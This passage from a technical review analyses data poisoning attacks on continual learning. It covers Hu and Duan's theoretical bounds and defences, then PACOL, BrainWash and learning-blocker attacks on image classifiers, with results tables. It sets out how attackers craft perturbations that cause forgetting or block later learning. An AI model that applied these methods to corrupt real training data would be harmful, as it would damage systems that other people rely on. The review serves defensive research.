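where c_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the penalty gives to the old parameter.

For the shifted attack, the adversary adds the same amount Δ to every label. The average error after T tasks is

Δ + c₁c₂…c_T (θ₀ − θ* − Δ).

Unless the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the learner never fully corrects its starting error, even without an attack. If it does, the attack makes the learner converge to θ* + Δ. A better penalty cannot prevent this, because unpoisoned data with a true parameter of θ* + Δ would look exactly the same as the poisoned data.

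In the non-shifted attack, the adversary adds independent noise with variance M to every label. The final parameter is a weighted average of the labels, plus a vanishing contribution from the starting point. Because the T weights sum to 1, their squares sum to at least 1/T, so the noise leaves a risk of at least M/T. If M equals T, the risk stays at 1 or more however many tasks arrive. M/T tends to zero only if M grows more slowly than T, which also explains where the line between bounded and unbounded attacks lies.

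The proof allows the adversary to poison every task, but "frequent" poisoning also includes poisoning one task in ten. Plain averaging would still fail in that case, because shifting a tenth of the tasks by Δ moves the average by Δ/10. A learner that could compare many tasks might do better, though. For example, if the unpoisoned tasks had no noise, they would agree exactly, and the learner could identify the poisoned ones.

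### Rejecting suspect tasks

If the adversary poisons only a few tasks, the learner can try to find and discard them. A large change in the parameters doesn't reliably indicate poisoning, because an unpoisoned task may also cause one by correcting damage from earlier attacks. Hu and Duan solve this problem with task-to-task verification, which combines the last two updates so that the influence of everything before them cancels.

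In the one-parameter example, their detection score is

d_t = |(θ_t − θ_{t−1})/(1 − c_t) − c_{t−1}(θ_{t−1} − θ_{t−2})/(1 − c_{t−1})|.

Substituting the update rule reduces this to |y_t − y_{t−1}|, the difference between the labels of the two latest tasks. The learner can calculate it from stored parameters and penalties without keeping the old data. When the score is too high, the learner cannot tell which of the two tasks caused it, so it discards both and returns to θ_{t−2}.

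For K poisoned tasks, the theorem gives a final risk of order K²/(ρT), where ρ is the allowed probability of a false alarm anywhere in the sequence. At fixed confidence, this is K²/T. The rate follows from two facts:

1. To keep false alarms rare over T tasks, the threshold for d_t² has to be of order T/ρ. An undetected perturbation can therefore have a squared size of that order.
2. The penalty gives each task a weight of about 1/T, so K such perturbations contribute at most about K² · (T/ρ)/T² to the risk.

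If large values of the honest noise are rare enough, a threshold of order log T works, and the learner can tolerate a number of attacks that grows with T, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

Rejecting tasks improves the rate only when the budget M grows faster than T. Without detection, K shifts of size √M move the average by at most about K√M/T, which gives a risk of K²M/T². If M grows in proportion to T, this risk is already of order K²/T.

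The proof also does not account for consecutive attacks, as a hand calculation shows. In this calculation, T = 1,000, the honest noise variance is 1 and ρ = 0.05, so the threshold for d_t is 200. The adversary adds 1,000 to the labels of the first four tasks.

1. The learner accepts task 1 without a check, because it has no earlier pair of updates.
2. Tasks 2, 3 and 4 closely match the tasks before them, so their scores stay near zero.
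3. Task 5 is honest and its score is about 1,000. The learner discards tasks 4 and 5.
4. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 remain in the model. After the last honest task they still leave an error of about 3, or a risk of about 9.

The theorem's bound for these numbers is 0.32. The proof treats each perturbation's effect on the score separately, but equal perturbations in neighbouring tasks cancel. Comparing every new task with an early task the learner trusts would close this gap, if honest tasks share a parameter.

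When they don't, a legitimate change of task raises the score just as an attack does. A learner trained on a long run of lions might discard the cats that come next.

### A penalty chosen against the worst noise

Discarding tasks is no use when the adversary poisons all of them. If the noise is bounded and has zero mean, the learner can instead choose H_t to limit the damage. In one direction with curvature γ, n samples and honest noise variance σ², a penalty λ changes the risk from R to

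[λ²R + γ(σ² + M)/n] / (λ + γ)².

Raising the penalty λ lets in less of the new noise but preserves more of the old error. Let γ = 1, n = 10, σ² = 1, M = 9 and R = 1. The risk under attack is then (λ² + 1)/(λ + 1)², which is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.5. A learner that ignored the attack would choose λ = 0.1 and expect a risk of 0.091, but its risk under attack would be 0.835. If no attack comes, however, λ = 1 gives a risk of 0.275 instead of 0.091.

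The penalty of 1 and the full noise budget form a saddle point because more noise helps the adversary at any finite penalty, and 1 is the learner's best response to the full budget. This game is easier than the ones with neural networks because the risk is convex in the weight c = λ/(λ + γ) and linear in the noise variance.

In the next round, the learner starts from a risk of 0.5, raises the penalty to 2 and lowers the risk to 1/3. Each round adds 1 to the reciprocal of the risk, so the risk after t tasks is 1/(1 + t).

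| Tasks | Equilibrium penalty, under attack | Penalty that ignores the attack, under attack | Best penalty, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.835 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

The attack reduces each task to about a tenth of its previous value. The equilibrium penalty helps a lot at first but hardly at all after a hundred tasks, because by then both penalties weight all the tasks almost equally.

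With several directions, the adversary can also choose where to put its noise. Take two directions with one sample each, curvatures of 4 and 1, a starting risk of 1 in each, σ² = 1 and M = 5. A learner that ignores the attack sets both penalties to 1. Each unit of noise then adds 0.16 to the risk in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, so the adversary puts all its noise in the second and the total risk is 1.95. The equilibrium penalties are 4 and 3. With these, each unit of noise adds 0.0625 to the risk in either direction, and the total risk falls to 1.25. Hu and Duan call the directions the learner equalises this way the protected set.

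They write that repeating this calculation for every task gives an upper bound on the risk whatever the adversary does. The same example contradicts this claim. At equilibrium the adversary splits its budget 3 to 2, and the learner records risks of 0.5 and 0.75 for the next round. But the adversary can put all 5 units in the second direction without losing anything in the current round, which makes the true risks 0.3125 and 0.9375. The learner's calculation for the second task then gives an upper bound of 0.936 on the total, while the adversary can reach 0.985. The excess is small, but it shows that solving each round separately does not solve the whole game.

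Hu and Duan also prove a faster convergence bound for the equilibrium penalty than for the standard penalty in a special case, where the protected set stays fixed and each direction's share of the remaining error settles down. Both bounds fall as 1/T, so any gain is in the constant. Even that gain disappears if the curvatures never change and the adversary always adds Gaussian noise in the direction with the lowest curvature. The learner can then do no better in the long run than average the tasks, which the standard penalty already does. The equilibrium penalty is therefore most useful over short sequences. It had lower risk than the standard penalty in their test on artificial data, which used only ten tasks and had very uneven curvatures.

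### One hundred tasks of images

Hu and Duan shuffled the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and split each set into 100 tasks of 500 images. Each task is therefore a random sample of images from all the classes, which fits the assumption of a shared solution but does not test forgetting between different kinds of task. For CIFAR-100, they trained one linear layer on 768 features from a frozen, pretrained network. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch.

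In the first experiment, the adversary poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks. The learner flagged a task when its detection score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five, and it detected all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while iCaRL, a replay method, and elastic weight consolidation without the detection check both learned more slowly. The individual attacks were barely visible in the CIFAR-100 accuracy curve, but each produced a clear peak in the detection score.

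These attacks were easy to detect, however. On CIFAR-100, the adversary added 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task, for a total squared size of 38.4 million. A careful attacker would choose a much smaller shift or repeat it in neighbouring tasks. The attacks also fall outside the theorem, because they changed inputs and the theorem covers only changes to labels.

Replay did better than elastic weight consolidation in this experiment. The replay method, iCaRL, stored five images per class for CIFAR-100 and ten for CIFAR-10, and these mostly clean examples limited how far a poisoned task could shift the model.

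The result reversed when the adversary added zero-mean noise to every CIFAR-100 task, with a budget of 2,000. iCaRL did significantly worse than elastic weight consolidation, and the penalty designed to counter the attack did better than both. Hu and Duan explain that their version of iCaRL is more sensitive to well-aimed noise because it doesn't penalize parameter changes. Its memory may be another reason, since the examples it stores are all poisoned when every task is.

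### Attacks that cause forgetting

The K²/T guarantee relies on later clean tasks to dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. If each task teaches something different, later tasks may never repair the damage, so a single poisoned task can cause lasting harm. Several experiments have tested this case.

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed that poisoned data in a new task can lower accuracy on one chosen earlier task. They attacked elastic weight consolidation and a similar method, synaptic intelligence, on variants of MNIST. A learner that has discarded its old data may not detect such an attack, because it can no longer measure accuracy on the old task.

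*PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) starts from a cruder attack, which inserts examples of the old task with wrong labels so that training on them produces a gradient that erases the old knowledge. PACOL instead perturbs examples of the new task, within a small limit and without changing their labels, until they produce a similar gradient. Liu and Ditzler poisoned the last two of five tasks to make the learner forget the first.

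| Learner and data | Share poisoned | Clean | PACOL, model known | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, rotated MNIST | 5% | 63.2% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | 1% | 87.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
| Generative replay, Split CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The figures are accuracies on the first task. Wrong labels did far more damage than PACOL on digits but were easier to detect. In one test, an outlier filter caught 98.5% of the mislabelled examples and 7.8% of PACOL's. On photos, neither attack had much effect with 1% of the data poisoned.

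*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who has the current model and the next task's data, but no old data and no knowledge of the learner's method. The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old images by searching for inputs that the model assigns to the old classes. The attacker then looks for noise to add to the new task's data so that one simulated training step on it raises the loss on those substitutes as much as possible. A "reckless" attacker tries only to cause forgetting, while a "cautious" one also tries to keep accuracy on the new task high enough to avoid suspicion.

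The table shows results for elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks. The attacker poisoned the tenth task and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range.

| Data in the tenth task | Average change on the first nine tasks | Accuracy on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 points | 68.3% |
| Random noise | −12.2 points | 57.5% |
| Cautious attack | −24.7 points | 42.2% |
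| Reckless attack | −29.1 points | 25.5% |

With a limit of 0.1, random noise caused no extra forgetting, while the reckless attack raised forgetting from 5.2 to 12.6 points, so the direction of the perturbation matters. But the reckless attack does not find the true maximum. Against two of the five methods that Abbasi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, the cautious attacker caused more forgetting at the 0.3 limit than the reckless one, even though the reckless attacker has fewer constraints and should do at least as well.

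They also tried stronger penalties as a defence, but these reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the learner lose much of its overall accuracy. This result does not contradict the equilibrium penalty, because that penalty rises only as far as the noise justifies and spreads its protection over the sensitive directions.

BrainWash is not strictly a zero-sum game. The reckless attacker wants a high loss on old tasks, while the learner minimises its loss on the new task plus a penalty. The cautious attacker, like the learner, also wants a low loss on the new task. In Hu and Duan's game, the players have exactly opposite aims because the learner minimises the same excess risk that the adversary maximises.

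### Attacks that block later learning

Poisoned data can also make future tasks harder to learn. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. *Catastrophic Learning*, published in August 2026, calls such data "learning blockers" and describes itself as the first study of attacks on plasticity, despite this earlier work.

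This attacker is much weaker than the others. It sees the data of only one task, knows nothing about the model or the other tasks, and applies standard image corruptions such as blur. In the experiment, it poisoned the third of five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, and the learner used distillation and stored no images. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

| Third task | First two tasks | Third task | Last two tasks |
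|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| Both classes corrupted | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| One class corrupted | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

Corrupting one class did more harm to the other tasks than corrupting both. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise the corruption instead of the object, and that this false clue interferes with later learning. With elastic weight consolidation, however, the same attack left accuracy on the last two tasks about the same (24.9%, compared with 24.0% without poison). When the learner trained on all the tasks together, the attack did not harm the clean classes. Stored clean images also countered the attack, as they did in Hu and Duan's first experiment.

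Their defence likewise returns to the previous parameters when a task looks suspicious, but it sets its threshold with an early task the learner assumes is clean. It caught 80% of the attacks on all classes and 60% of those on half the classes, with overall accuracies of 92.3% and 86.2%. However, 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also be 92% accurate. The figures imply that about half the alarms were false for the attack on all classes and about two thirds for the attack on half the classes.

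*Catastrophic Learning* gives the attacker more knowledge. The attacker needs the data of one task and the label of another, and four of the six attacks also require the model and the learning method, or a good copy. The study ran 4,480 simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, about half of them without an attack for comparison. Each task contained one class. The three learners were iCaRL and ER-ACE, which replay stored examples, and DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones.

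| Attack | What the attacker changes | Accuracy on the target class, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | Gives the previous class the target's label | Lower for all three learners, by up to 40% for DER |
| Image exchange | Replaces the previous class's images with the target's | Partly lower for iCaRL and ER-ACE, not for DER |
| Attraction or repulsion, same task | Perturbs the target's own images slightly | Close to zero in most cases |
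| Attraction, preceding task | Perturbs the previous class's images slightly | Unchanged for DER, slightly lower in five of eight cases for ER-ACE, higher in five of eight for iCaRL |
| Repulsion, preceding task | Perturbs the previous class's images slightly | Lower in four of eight cases for DER, mostly unchanged for ER-ACE, mixed for iCaRL |

Attraction alters images so that the model's predictions move towards another class's label, and repulsion alters them so that the predictions move away from it. On MNIST, label exchange lowered iCaRL's accuracy on the target class by up to 62%, and image exchange lowered it by up to 60%. Image exchange did the most damage when the attacker poisoned the first task and targeted the last task.

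An attacker can block a class in advance by relabelling or replacing a whole earlier task, but such poison is easy to see. The attacks that nearly erased the target class perturbed that class's own training images, which is ordinary poisoning of the current task. Only the two "preceding" attacks combine a barely visible change with a clean target task, and their effects were small and inconsistent, even reducing forgetting in some cases. The study used only one order of classes, so it cannot separate the effect of an attack's timing from the effect of the two classes involved.
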